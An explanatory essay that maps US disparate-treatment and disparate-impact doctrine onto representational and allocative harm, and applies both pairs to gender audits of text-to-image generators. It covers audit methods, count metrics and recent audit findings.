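# Disparate impact, disparate treatment and gender audits of image generators

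## What do the two legal categories and the two kinds of harm mean?

An image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. It consists of a text-to-image model and any filters and hidden instructions its provider adds. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but the person in the picture will usually look like a man or a woman. Researchers audit these systems for gender bias by generating many pictures, then measuring how often women and men appear and how the pictures show them. "Bias" is a loose word for what they find, and two pairs of concepts could make it more precise.

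US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as sex, and either a discriminatory motive or an explicit sex-based rule can prove it. Disparate impact means that a practice that is neutral on its face has an unjustified unequal effect on a protected group. Research on AI distinguishes representational harm from allocative harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted, including when it is stereotyped, demeaned or left out. Allocative harm comes from the unequal distribution of resources such as jobs, credit, housing and services.

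Congress and the Supreme Court developed the legal categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact between 1964 and 1991, largely in disputes about jobs. A small group of researchers proposed the distinction between the two kinds of harm in 2017. The two vocabularies now appear together, for instance in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, where Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) try to connect the legal and technical literature. Whether the legal categories can also be used to classify the numbers that auditors of image generators produce depends on what the four terms cover and what an auditor does.

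### Disparate treatment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the federal statute against employment discrimination. Its core provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2*, makes it unlawful for an employer to fire or refuse to hire an individual, or otherwise to discriminate in pay or conditions, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." The provision therefore requires an employer, a decision about a person, and a reason for the decision. The reason causes most of the difficulty. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over promotion exams for firefighters, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) explained that a plaintiff must establish a discriminatory intent or motive, though the intent need not involve ill will.

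The easiest cases are those in which the employer has stated its reason. In 1966, the manufacturer Martin Marietta turned Ida Phillips away because it did not accept applications from mothers of preschool-age children, though it employed men with children of that age. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp* (1971) that an employer may not do this without business necessity. It did not matter that women without young children could still apply, because the relevant comparison was between mothers and fathers in the same position.

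Few employers are so candid, so courts allow a plaintiff to prove motive with circumstantial evidence. She can begin by showing that she applied for an open position, was qualified, and was rejected in circumstances that suggest unlawful discrimination. The Court restated this test in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in a passage that Rieders Travis' *Civil Rights* reproduces. *Ames* also settled that courts cannot demand stronger evidence from a plaintiff who belongs to a majority group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). Since 1991, it has been enough that sex was "a motivating factor", even if the employer had other reasons too.

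Statistics can help to prove a motive as well as a disparate impact. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government presented figures showing that a trucking company's well-paid long-distance driving jobs went overwhelmingly to white workers, along with testimony about specific incidents. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the two together as proof that the company had regularly and purposefully treated Black and Spanish-surnamed workers less favourably.

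Lawyers often translate the doctrine into a rule about the inputs to decision-making software. As Zollo and colleagues describe it, the system should not use the protected trait as a feature in its decisions.

### Disparate impact

The 1964 Act did not expressly ban practices that merely produce unequal results, but the U.S. Supreme Court read such a ban into it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Before the Act took effect in July 1965, Duke Power had openly confined Black employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify by passing two general aptitude tests. The requirements were the same for everyone, but in North Carolina 34% of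 white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

The Supreme Court did not dispute the lower courts' finding that Duke Power's requirements had no discriminatory purpose, but it still ruled against the company. It held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the test of such a practice is business necessity. Duke Power had adopted its requirements without any real study of whether they predicted good work, and there was evidence that they did not. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform satisfactorily and win promotions.

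Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The provision remains there, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found constitutional problems with it in a June 2026 opinion that Morenoff (2026) discusses. The test has three steps, which an earlier U.S. Supreme Court case about sex, *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), illustrates well. Dianne Rawlinson, a 22-year-old graduate who had studied correctional psychology, applied to be a prison guard in Alabama. The state rejected her because she weighed less than the 120 pounds required by a state statute, which also set a minimum height of 5 feet 2 inches.

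1. **The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.** Rawlinson relied on national figures, by which the two minimums together would exclude 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men. Alabama objected that she had no data on actual applicants. The Court replied that a woman who knows her own height and weight may see no point in applying, so that the pool of applicants can itself hide the effect.
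2. **The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.** Alabama argued that height and weight stand in for strength. It produced no evidence connecting them to the strength that a guard needs, and it lost at this step.
3. **The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's legitimate needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.** Rawlinson did not have to go this far, but the Court supplied an alternative anyway: if strength is what matters, the state could test applicants for strength.

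The outcome depends a good deal on the justification the employer offers at step two. Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and two others, agreed with the result but thought Alabama might have fared better if it had argued that guards need to *look* strong.

A plaintiff can therefore open a disparate-impact case with a statistical gap, but the gap alone does not decide it. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to judge whether a gap is large enough to treat as evidence of adverse impact. In *Ricci*, minority candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found no strong basis for thinking that the city would have been liable had it used the results. The exams were job related, and the record did not establish that the city had refused an equally valid alternative. Title VII also does not require an employer's workforce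 to match the population, and it expressly provides that an imbalance between a workforce and the surrounding community creates no duty to give any group preferential treatment.

*Dothard* also contained a disparate-treatment claim, which failed. While the suit was pending, Alabama's prison authorities adopted a regulation that used the sex of the guard to fill posts involving close contact with inmates. In practice it closed about three-quarters of the state's guard jobs to women. The regulation distinguished by sex explicitly, so no statistics were needed to show it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the neutral rule but upheld this one under a narrow statutory exception for jobs in which sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", because of the extreme violence and understaffing in Alabama's prisons for men. The categories are two routes to liability, each with its own defences,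 and neither is simply a more serious version of the other. For example, business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination under the 1991 text.

A current lawsuit over hiring software shows that the two legal theories can lead to different results on the same facts. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and got none of them. He sued under both theories. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the disparate-treatment claim because it lacked sufficient signs of intent, but let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. This account comes from *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a report by an advocacy group, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The report argues that cases against algorithms will often go this way because developers seldom leave evidence of a motive. The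 group has a position to defend, but the Workday ruling fits its prediction.

### Representational and allocative harm

The AI researchers Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the other distinction in a 2017 paper. Crawford presented it to a wider audience the same year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote lecture at the machine-learning conference then known as NIPS. Much of the early research on fair algorithms had dealt with systems that decide who gets something, such as a loan or release before trial, and the new distinction gave a name to the kind of harm that research had left out.

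Gizmodo reported Crawford's definition of an allocative harm, which occurs "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Her example was a bank whose AI keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms occur when systems reinforce the subordination of some groups along lines of identity, and she added that they can happen whether or not anyone loses a resource. She described allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. This difference matters for auditing because an audit has to produce numerical results.

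Barocas and Wallach, two of the four originators, returned to the subject with Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of software that tags photographs. One of their examples of representational harm is an image search for "doctor" that returns more pictures of men than of women. The worry is that such results affect people's beliefs about women, and so women's standing in society, even though no woman loses a job at the moment of the search. Katzman and colleagues insist that representational harms concern the position of a group, and through it every member, and are not injuries to specific individuals. Zollo and colleagues also use the term for image generators that produce far fewer women for prompts such as "doctor" or "lawyer".

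Crawford presented the two harms as connected. She cited Latanya Sweeney's 2013 finding that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements are themselves a harmful depiction, and an employer who sees them when looking up an applicant may also act on them.

Later writers still use these two categories of harm but find them insufficient. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy based on a review of 172 pieces of computing research, keeps both and adds quality-of-service harms, interpersonal harms and harms to society at large.

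### How an audit works

In the civil rights era, organisations checked for discrimination by sending out pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike except for one trait, such as race, and comparing how landlords or employers treated them. Researchers later sent employers résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) applied this method to language models. They wrote 42 prompt templates asking for advice about a named person, filled each with 40 different names, and ran every combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 responses. They repeated the prompts because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

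An audit of an image generator follows the same outline, with one extra step, because a picture does not come with a number attached.

The auditor first chooses prompts. A neutral prompt names a role or activity but no gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". Paired prompts are identical except for the gender word, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The choice determines what the audit can find, because neutral prompts leave the figure's gender open, while paired prompts fix it so that the auditor can see what else changes. Katzman and colleagues describe a similar division in research on image tagging, between studies that compare distributions and studies that vary one aspect of an image and check whether the tags change.

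Next, the auditor generates many images for each prompt, because a single picture of a male doctor is not evidence of a pattern. The same prompt can produce a picture of a woman on the next attempt.

A human labeller or a classifier then assigns a gender to each generated figure. The assigned gender is called perceived gender, because the figure has no gender identity of its own. Labelling is less reliable than the precise percentages in the results make it seem. Katzman and colleagues point out that two-way gender classification assumes that gender is visible in a person's appearance and that there are only two genders, and both assumptions are contested. An auditor may also label other features, such as clothing or pose.

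In the last step, an auditor using paired prompts compares the pictures of women with the pictures of men. With neutral prompts, the auditor compares the images with a benchmark, meaning a distribution they ought to resemble, and there is more than one candidate. Suppose 30 of 100 generated doctors look like women. That is 20 fewer than equal shares would require, but the shortfall may be smaller, or there may be none, if the benchmark is the share of women among doctors in a given country. Crawford raised this difficulty in her lecture when she asked whether "neutral" should mean the world as it is today and, if so, how to account for the years of discrimination that shaped it.

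A gender audit of an image generator produces one of two kinds of measurement. A count metric records how many generated figures are perceived as women and how many as men, as in the 30 doctors out of 100. A rendering metric records how the generator depicts women and men: their pose, clothing, sexualisation and setting, or how faithfully each picture follows its prompt.

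## Do the legal categories line up with the kinds of harm?

The two kinds of measurement seem at first to match the two legal categories. If a generator draws female doctors in tight clothes and male doctors in scrubs, it appears to treat women differently, so a rendering metric looks like evidence of disparate treatment, and the harm seems representational. If a generator draws 30 women among 100 doctors, it appears to allocate places in the pictures unequally, so a count metric looks like evidence of disparate impact, and the harm seems allocative.

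Some research makes the pairing look natural. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of measures used in AI ethics, links 104 measures to representational harm and 198 to allocative harm. The review classes counts of how often protected groups appear in a system's output as representational measures, but describes them as similar to the allocative ones. Engelmann and Susser (2026) offer an explanation in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*. Researchers who count how often a system associates each group with a role are borrowing the logic of demographic parity, a criterion from work on automated decisions that says every group should receive an outcome at the same rate.

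The legal terms also have practical advantages. Lawyers, regulators and personnel departments already know them, and unlike the word "bias", the terms separate the cause of a difference from its result. Suppose an audit finds 90 men in 100 pictures of executives. Someone at the provider may have written an instruction to draw men, or the model may have reproduced a pattern in its training pictures. An auditor who has to choose between "treatment" and "impact" must decide which explanation the evidence supports, and the count alone can't establish that anyone wrote an instruction.

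That is a good reason to keep cause and result apart, but it doesn't show that disparate treatment goes with representational harm. The cases in which courts developed the doctrine point the other way. Ida Phillips lost the chance of a job because of Martin Marietta's rule about mothers, which was disparate treatment. In *Dothard*, women were kept out of work as prison guards both by neutral size minimums, which had a disparate impact, and by an explicit sex-based regulation, which was disparate treatment. The kind of loss was the same.

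### Cause and consequence

Either legal category can occur with either kind of harm, because the legal categories depend on how a difference arises and the kinds of harm depend on what it does to people.

| | Representational harm | Allocative harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparate treatment** | A provider's hidden instruction tells the model to draw executives as men. | A photo-editing tool has a rule that refuses edits to photos of women but allows the same edits to photos of men. |
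| **Disparate impact** | The prompt "CEO" yields mostly men, though neither the user nor the provider specified a gender. | A nudity filter that applies one standard to every picture blocks more legitimate requests from sellers of women's clothing. |

The hidden instruction, the editing rule and the nudity filter are invented examples. The "CEO" example simplifies the skews that audits of real generators report. The row labels describe only the mechanism, not whether any of the four would be unlawful.

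The two representational examples could produce identical pictures, so an auditor couldn't determine which row they belong in by counting or comparing the images alone. In the allocative examples, the person in the picture may not be the person using the tool. The editing rule sorts photos by the sex of the person shown, so it turns away a man who wants to retouch a portrait of his wife but not a woman retouching a portrait of her son. Although the rule is explicit about sex, it doesn't consistently turn away women.

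Suppose 100 sellers of women's clothing and 100 sellers of men's clothing each make one legitimate request, and the nudity filter blocks 30 of the requests for women's clothing and 5 of those for men's. Within each trade, it blocks requests from women and men at the same rate. If women run 80 of the women's-clothing shops and 30 of the men's-clothing shops, the filter blocks about 23% of women's requests and 11% of men's. If women run half the shops in each trade, it blocks 17.5% of requests from each sex. The filter treats women's clothing the same way in both cases, but it affects female sellers more than male sellers only in the first. An auditor who tests prompts without knowing who sends them can't tell which case applies.

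There is evidence on refusals, though it doesn't compare women with men. For *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) sent Meta's image generator prompts for sexualised pictures of teenage girls, to check whether it refused them equally often across groups. They ran each prompt at least 15 times, keeping the number small to avoid being blocked. When the prompt called the girl a high-school student instead of giving her age as 14, refusals fell by 91% for Black girls and by 74% for White girls. Castleman and Korolova connect unequal refusal with distributive injustice, because a system may be less likely to block harmful depictions of some vulnerable groups. The system is then distributing protection from degrading pictures unequally, so the same refusals involve both distributive and representational harm.

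The columns don't cover every kind of harm either. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) proposes a third category, aspirational harm, for systems that narrow the futures people can imagine for themselves. A girl who sees only male executives may find it harder to picture herself running a company, even if she loses no job and comes to believe nothing insulting about women.

### A decision about a person

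The table uses the legal terms without a condition that both doctrines share, which is that someone has made, or will make, a decision about a person. The wording of Title VII makes this plain for disparate treatment. The condition also holds for disparate impact, though that doctrine looks more statistical, because the complaint is that an employer's test shut people out of jobs.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) is the best illustration because it concerns stereotypes. Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse when the partners in her office proposed her for partnership in 1982. She was the only woman among 88 candidates, at a firm where 7 of the 662 partners were women. She had played a key role in winning a large State Department contract, and the trial judge found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record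 of securing major contracts. The firm admitted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and put 20 on hold, including Hopkins. One partner had described her as "macho" and another had recommended "a course at charm school". The partner who explained the decision to her advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely".

Hopkins needed more than the remarks to win the case. Both her supporters and her opponents among the partners had complained that she was harsh with staff, and the judge accepted that the firm had not made this up. Justice Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, said that stereotyped remarks at work do not inevitably prove that gender played a part in a particular decision. The plaintiff must show that the employer relied on her gender. Hopkins could show how the remarks had entered into the decision. The firm invited comments from all its partners,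 some of the comments came from stereotypes, the board that decided on her candidacy gave the comments great weight, and the firm never disowned the stereotyped ones. Price Waterhouse dismissed this as "discrimination in the air". Brennan adopted Hopkins's reply that it was discrimination "brought to ground and visited upon" an employee. The Court still sent the case back, because the lower courts had demanded too high a standard of proof from the firm when it argued that it would have made the same decision anyway.

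AI researchers would class the partners' idea of how a woman should behave under representational harm, and Hopkins being denied partnership under allocative harm. She had a claim because the board's decision connected the two. So even in a disparate-treatment case centred on a stereotype, the law addressed an allocative injury. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that disparate treatment is the legal name for harmful depiction.

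An image generator that draws female executives smiling and made up, and male executives with folded arms, repeats much of what Hopkins heard from her colleagues. Brennan explained a motivating factor by imagining that someone asks the employer for its reasons at the moment of the decision and gets a truthful answer. Gender played a part if one of those reasons would be that the applicant was a woman. A generated picture involves no applicant and no such decision, because the executive isn't a person and nobody is deciding anything about the women whose standing the picture may lower. But when generative AI itself decides whom to hire or whether to approve a loan, existing discrimination law applies directly, as Zollo and colleagues note.

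*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) makes a broader objection, drawing partly on the legal scholar Towfigh, who has argued that anti-discrimination law was designed for misconduct by identifiable actors. On this argument, disparate impact still requires an identifiable practice that produces the disparity, and generative AI offers no equivalent target. This seems right about the "CEO" pictures, where the skew comes from a whole model and the data behind it. But it goes too far as a claim about every product, because a provider could find and remove the hidden instruction, the editing rule or the nudity filter in its own system. The hidden instruction involves no decision about a person, whereas the editing rule and the filter each block a user's request. The need for such a decision therefore separates the kinds of harm (the table's columns), not the legal categories (its rows), because employment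 law developed both categories for allocative harm.

### Finer distinctions between harms

Several groups of researchers have divided the broad category of representational harm into narrower types. These types capture differences that disparate treatment and disparate impact cannot, because the two legal categories describe only how a gap arises.

Katzman and colleagues studied software that tags photographs and distinguished four ways it can harm a social group. It can stereotype, demean or erase the group, or reify it by treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. For example, tagging female doctors as nurses stereotypes women, and failing to apply the tag "person" to someone in a hijab erases Muslims. Both can happen without a rule about sex or religion, so a lawyer might classify both as disparate impact, although the harms are quite different. Katzman and colleagues also identify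 a harm to individuals, which occurs when a system assigns people to a gender or another group without their involvement. Audits of image generators avoid this harm because generated figures have no identity of their own, but classifiers that sort the figures into two genders can still reify gender.

The same study undermines any attempt to read the harm off the metric. Katzman and colleagues grouped existing measurements into five approaches:

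- looking for particular offensive tags or pairings of tags and images;
- comparing distributions;
- comparing accuracy across groups;
- changing one aspect of an image to see whether the tags change;
- inspecting the model's internal representations.

They then found an example of each approach measuring each of the four harms. For instance, comparing distributions can expose a stereotype when a system gives men tags about professions and women tags about appearance, or a demeaning pattern when it gives the tag "beautiful" mostly to white people. These examples don't establish how well each approach works, but they show that the same kind of count can measure different harms. This applies to generating images as well as tagging them.

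Katzman and colleagues add that a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Removing gender tags avoids reifying gender, but it can also erase women when their gender matters to the picture, as in a photograph of a suffragist march. A developer who learns only that the tags have a disparate impact won't know which of these problems to fix.

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does from the effects of what it does. They draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of language. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" utters a string of words and, in doing so, makes a request. The request then has effects, which may include someone passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts comparable to requesting, and harm as an effect of those acts. An output causes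 representational harm when it further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, and allocative harm when it enacts the hierarchy by distributing power, resources or opportunities along its lines.

This is another distinction between consequences, and either disparate treatment or disparate impact could produce each one. The framework also differs from disparate treatment in how it handles motive. Corvi and colleagues reject the idea that a generative system has intentions, and they hold that the meaning of its output comes from how people interpret it. An auditor following them could classify a picture as demeaning without showing that anyone meant to demean. That classification alone would not establish disparate treatment, which requires a motive or an explicit rule.

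The framework fits image counts less well. Corvi and colleagues built it for language and for single outputs, and they expect it would need some adaptation for pictures and distributions. They class "Women are terrible at math" as a stereotype, but not "Sally is terrible at math", which may just be true of Sally. One picture of a male chief executive resembles the sentence about Sally, since it shows a particular man and implies nothing about women. Any stereotype would emerge only over many pictures, which someone who asked for one will never see. They also define entrenchment as happening when the system produces the output, so entrenchment in this sense can't be evidence that a picture changed anyone's beliefs. They treat effects on beliefs separately, as something that may follow at once or later.

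In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify five types of harm from gender bias in image generators, each corresponding to a question. They included a type only if the fairness literature had already established it, studies of image generators had documented it, and it would help an auditor decide what evidence to collect.

| Type of harm | Question for the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
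| Representational | Who appears? | Neutral prompts mostly produce men. |
| Stereotyping | How does the generator portray them? | Nurses are women and engineers are men. |
| Dignitary | Is the portrayal degrading? | Female game characters wear less than male ones. |
| Quality-of-service | Does the generator work equally well for each gender? | A request for a female doctor produces a nurse. |
| Downstream allocative impact | Could the pictures influence decisions or beliefs about who belongs in a role? | Police use a generated sketch that makes the suspect a man by default. |

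Luna and colleagues use "representational" only for the question of who appears, while most writers would also include stereotyping and dignitary harms. Their last type covers both effects on viewers' implicit bias, which Katzman and colleagues would count as representational, and effects on actual decisions. The quality-of-service type is the most useful addition for an auditor with paired prompts. A user who asks for a female doctor and gets a nurse has received worse service as well as a stereotyped picture, and neither "treatment" nor "impact" distinguishes the two complaints.

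They also sort the available metrics into three categories. Gender-prediction metrics assign a gender to each figure, then compare the totals or check whether the figure has the gender that the prompt requested. Embedding-similarity metrics compare the lists of numbers by which a model represents images, without assigning a gender to each figure. They can test, for example, whether pictures from a neutral prompt lie closer to pictures of men or of women. Downstream-task metrics run the generated images through another process, such as a detector for sexual content, or show them to people and test for a change in implicit bias. Of the 38 methods in their catalogue, 28 use gender prediction. Researchers have mostly measured who appears in the pictures, and much less often whether a picture demeans the person in it or affects the people who look at it.

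Luna and colleagues designed a reporting template called a THUMB card (for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias") to connect harms with metrics. An auditor fills in where the generator will be used, how bias might show up there, which harms could plausibly follow, and which metrics would test for them. The three sample cards follow the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act and cover police sketches, public communication about health and other topics, and educational or creative pictures. A tendency to draw men appears on all three, but the harm it could cause differs. In a classroom illustration, it may teach children that a job is for men, and a light check of the proportions may be enough. In a police sketch, it may point an investigation at the wrong person, so the card calls for all three categories of metric and full documentation of the settings.

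Luna and colleagues treat each harm as a hypothesis about a particular use, so a deviation in a metric is not yet a harm. They also make allocative impact conditional on deployment. The two legal categories don't include that condition, because a model's skew has the same origin whether the picture ends up in a textbook or a police file. The cards are still a proposal, and Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the whole procedure in practice.

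Engelmann and Susser focus more on how to judge whether a depiction is harmful than on subdividing harm. They argue that researchers who study fair distribution assume a system informs decisions about people. Generative AI mainly expresses things, and critics of its depictions have tended to judge them by accuracy, which Engelmann and Susser think is a mistake. They cite Safiya Noble's finding that image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women. Those results were more or less accurate for the United States at the time, but they arguably still reinforced associations that keep women in a lower position.

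Their alternative comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adults can deal with one another as peers. To do so, people need enough material resources and institutions that don't systematically devalue people like them. Fraser's example of a Black banker on Wall Street who can't get a taxi shows that someone can have plenty of money and still lack equal standing. People can also lose income without being devalued, as when a company lays off workers for profit. Low pay and sexually objectifying images can both hold women back, and correcting one won't automatically correct the other. Fraser's account gives the distinction between representational and allocative harm a deeper basis than the legal categories could, because it explains why a loss of standing is unjust even when no one loses resources.

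Fraser denies that any metric or algorithm can calculate parity of participation, and Engelmann and Susser accept that people have to work it out through public argument. They concede that people can reasonably object to deliberately unrepresentative pictures, perhaps on grounds of reliability and trust. Their theory therefore gives no threshold to an auditor who finds 30 women among 100 generated doctors. It does rule out treating a match with the real workforce as proof that the pictures are harmless.

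## Are unequal numbers of men and women in images a disparate impact?

Counts of women and men in pictures from neutral prompts closely resemble the evidence in a disparate-impact case. Dianne Rawlinson challenged Alabama's height and weight minimums, which didn't mention sex but would exclude far more women than men. Similarly, an auditor might request 100 pictures of a teacher, without mentioning sex, and get 83 men. Whether the similarity extends further depends on what the count measures and whether image generation has anything that corresponds to the other elements of a claim.

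### Four ways to report a count

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 100 pictures of teachers with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, and a classifier labelled 17 of the figures as women and 83 as men. In the US labour statistics they used, women hold 74% of the corresponding jobs. An auditor can report this result in four ways, using F for the number of figures perceived as women and M for the number perceived as men.

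- The female share of a prompt is F / (F + M). For the teachers, it is 17 / (17 + 83) = 0.17.
- The mean absolute deviation from equal shares takes the distance between each prompt's female share, s, and one half, then averages the distances over all n prompts: (|s₁ − 0.5| + |s₂ − 0.5| + … + |sₙ − 0.5|) / n. With teachers as the only prompt, it is |0.17 − 0.5| = 0.33.
- The total variation distance is half the sum, over all groups, of |P − Q|, where P is a group's share of the images and Q is its share of the benchmark. With the US workforce as the benchmark, it is ½ × (|0.17 − 0.74| + |0.83 − 0.26|) = 0.57.
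- The gap from workforce share is s − w, where w is women's share of the occupation. Here it is 0.17 − 0.74 = −0.57, or 57 percentage points too few women.

With only two groups, the total variation distance is the absolute value of the gap, so it doesn't show whether women or men are underrepresented. It is more useful for race, where an auditor has several groups to compare.

The mean absolute deviation reveals imbalances that cancel out in the overall female share. A generator that draws only male surgeons and only female nurses has a female share of 0.5 across the two prompts, which looks perfectly balanced, but its mean absolute deviation is 0.5, the worst possible score.

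Only the female share can be reported without choosing a benchmark. Given the same prompts, a later model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, produced 55 women in 100 pictures of teachers. That is 5 points above equal shares, well within the sampling error of roughly 10 points for a sample this size, but 19 points below the workforce figure. An auditor who compared the pictures with equal shares could report that the later model had fixed the problem, while one who used the workforce figure could report that it hadn't.

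### What recent audits found

In the largest of the recent audits, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and the 575 occupations in US labour statistics. They generated 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open models, varying the wording with phrases such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague". They then used software to locate the people and label their perceived gender. After they discarded pictures with nobody in them, with no clear gender, or with both women and men, 2,293,295 remained.

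Women appeared in about 88% of the images for baby care and 85% of those for crafts, but in only 8% for car maintenance and 3% for mowing the lawn. Prompts that named only a place produced far more images of men than of women. Mowing one's own lawn involves no hiring, so the skew extends far outside the situations that employment law was written for.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) focused on jobs and commercial products. In July 2025, Contreras sent 75 prompts, divided into three equal groups, to 13 generators. Each model produced one picture per prompt, except for ten refusals, which left 965 pictures to score. Men appeared in 61.0% of them. Contreras also collected workforce figures for each job.

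| Type of job | Men in the images | Men in the US workforce | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% | +11.9 points |
| No strong stereotype | 68.3% | 49.8% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% | +5.5 points |

In every row, the share of men is larger in the images than in the workforce. Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, but that is true only of the stereotypically male jobs. In the stereotypically female ones, the slight excess of men weakens the stereotype. The excess is largest in jobs with no strong stereotype, where it is hardest to justify. These results call for caution because the workforce figures are medians of what four language models retrieved from official sources, and because Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose software wrote the prompts and scored the images.

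Gupta and Brown found that four versions of Stable Diffusion also overrepresent men. They generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations using five prompt templates, and 76.4% of the pictures showed men. Even in the ten occupations that have historically been women's work, 57.6% showed men. On average, the share of women in the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the version. The share of men was 77.0% in the first version, 81.0% in the widely used SDXL and 70.1% in the later SD 3 Medium.

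An overall percentage depends on the list of prompts as well as on the model, so the gap between 61.0% and 76.4% doesn't show that one set of models is worse. If Contreras had used only stereotypically male and female jobs, with twice as many male ones, the overall figure for the same generators would have been about 69.5%. Refusals also affect the percentage. Amazon's Titan generator looks balanced at 48.5% men, but it declined nine prompts, mostly for authority figures. If all nine had produced men, its share would have been about 55%.

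Some products lean the other way. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 on four prompts that named no occupation: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Each model produced 1,600 pictures. Google's drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. The combined figure of 61.5% women looks mild but doesn't describe either model, because they lean in opposite directions.

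The OpenAI model's gender split also differed sharply between near-synonyms. "A human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" produced 72.5% women. Its overall female share of 29.4% is about 21 points below an equal share, but the mean absolute deviation over the four prompts is about 32 points, because the surplus of women from one prompt partly offsets the surplus of men from the others in the overall share.

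In an older case of female skew, DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 jobs that Hammad and Sowah (2025) tested in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*. These included chief executives (78% women) and pilots (73%).

There is less evidence on newer generators, but it doesn't suggest that the skew has gone away. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) used 25 prompts drawn from university lecture topics to generate 500 pictures with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Two people labelled every picture. Pictures of groups were fairly balanced, but pictures of one person mostly showed men. An audit that uses only group scenes could therefore miss the skew in pictures of one person, such as a programmer on a lecture slide.

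*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, October 2026) reported that the commercial generator Midjourney drew men in 73.9% of 134 pictures covering 67 occupations. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the job, as in "someone who helps people in hospital". Some of that difference may arise because a description can fit more than one occupation. The overall tilt towards men is clear, but the audit can't estimate the share of women for any particular job because it has only one picture for each job and wording.

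In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 on how stereotyped their pictures are when the prompt leaves a trait open. Both averaged above 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. These scores can't replace a count of men and women, because only 370 of the 1,831 scenes concern gender and Dai and colleagues kept only scenes in which another model had already leaned towards the stereotype. The scores do show that several generators share the same defaults.

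### What a gender label can measure

All of these numbers depend on someone or something deciding which figures in the images are women. Dong and Wang (2026) examine when such decisions are good enough in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They argue that a label never deserves authority over a person's gender, because a label imposed from outside limits people's ability to determine their own gender, but that a set of labels can sometimes measure a disparity well. Critics of gender classifiers often fail to separate these two issues.

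Generated pictures are among the easier cases for gender labeling because the figures in them aren't real people who could be misgendered. Labels of perceived gender are the right kind of data for testing whether viewers would see mostly men.

The labels also have to be accurate, and auditors check this with varying care. A human rater agreed with Contreras's software on 135 of 140 pictures. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one of the two authors checked 50 pictures and agreed with the classifier on 48. Errors at these rates couldn't turn an even split into 76.4% men, but they could matter for a result as close to even as 55 women in 100.

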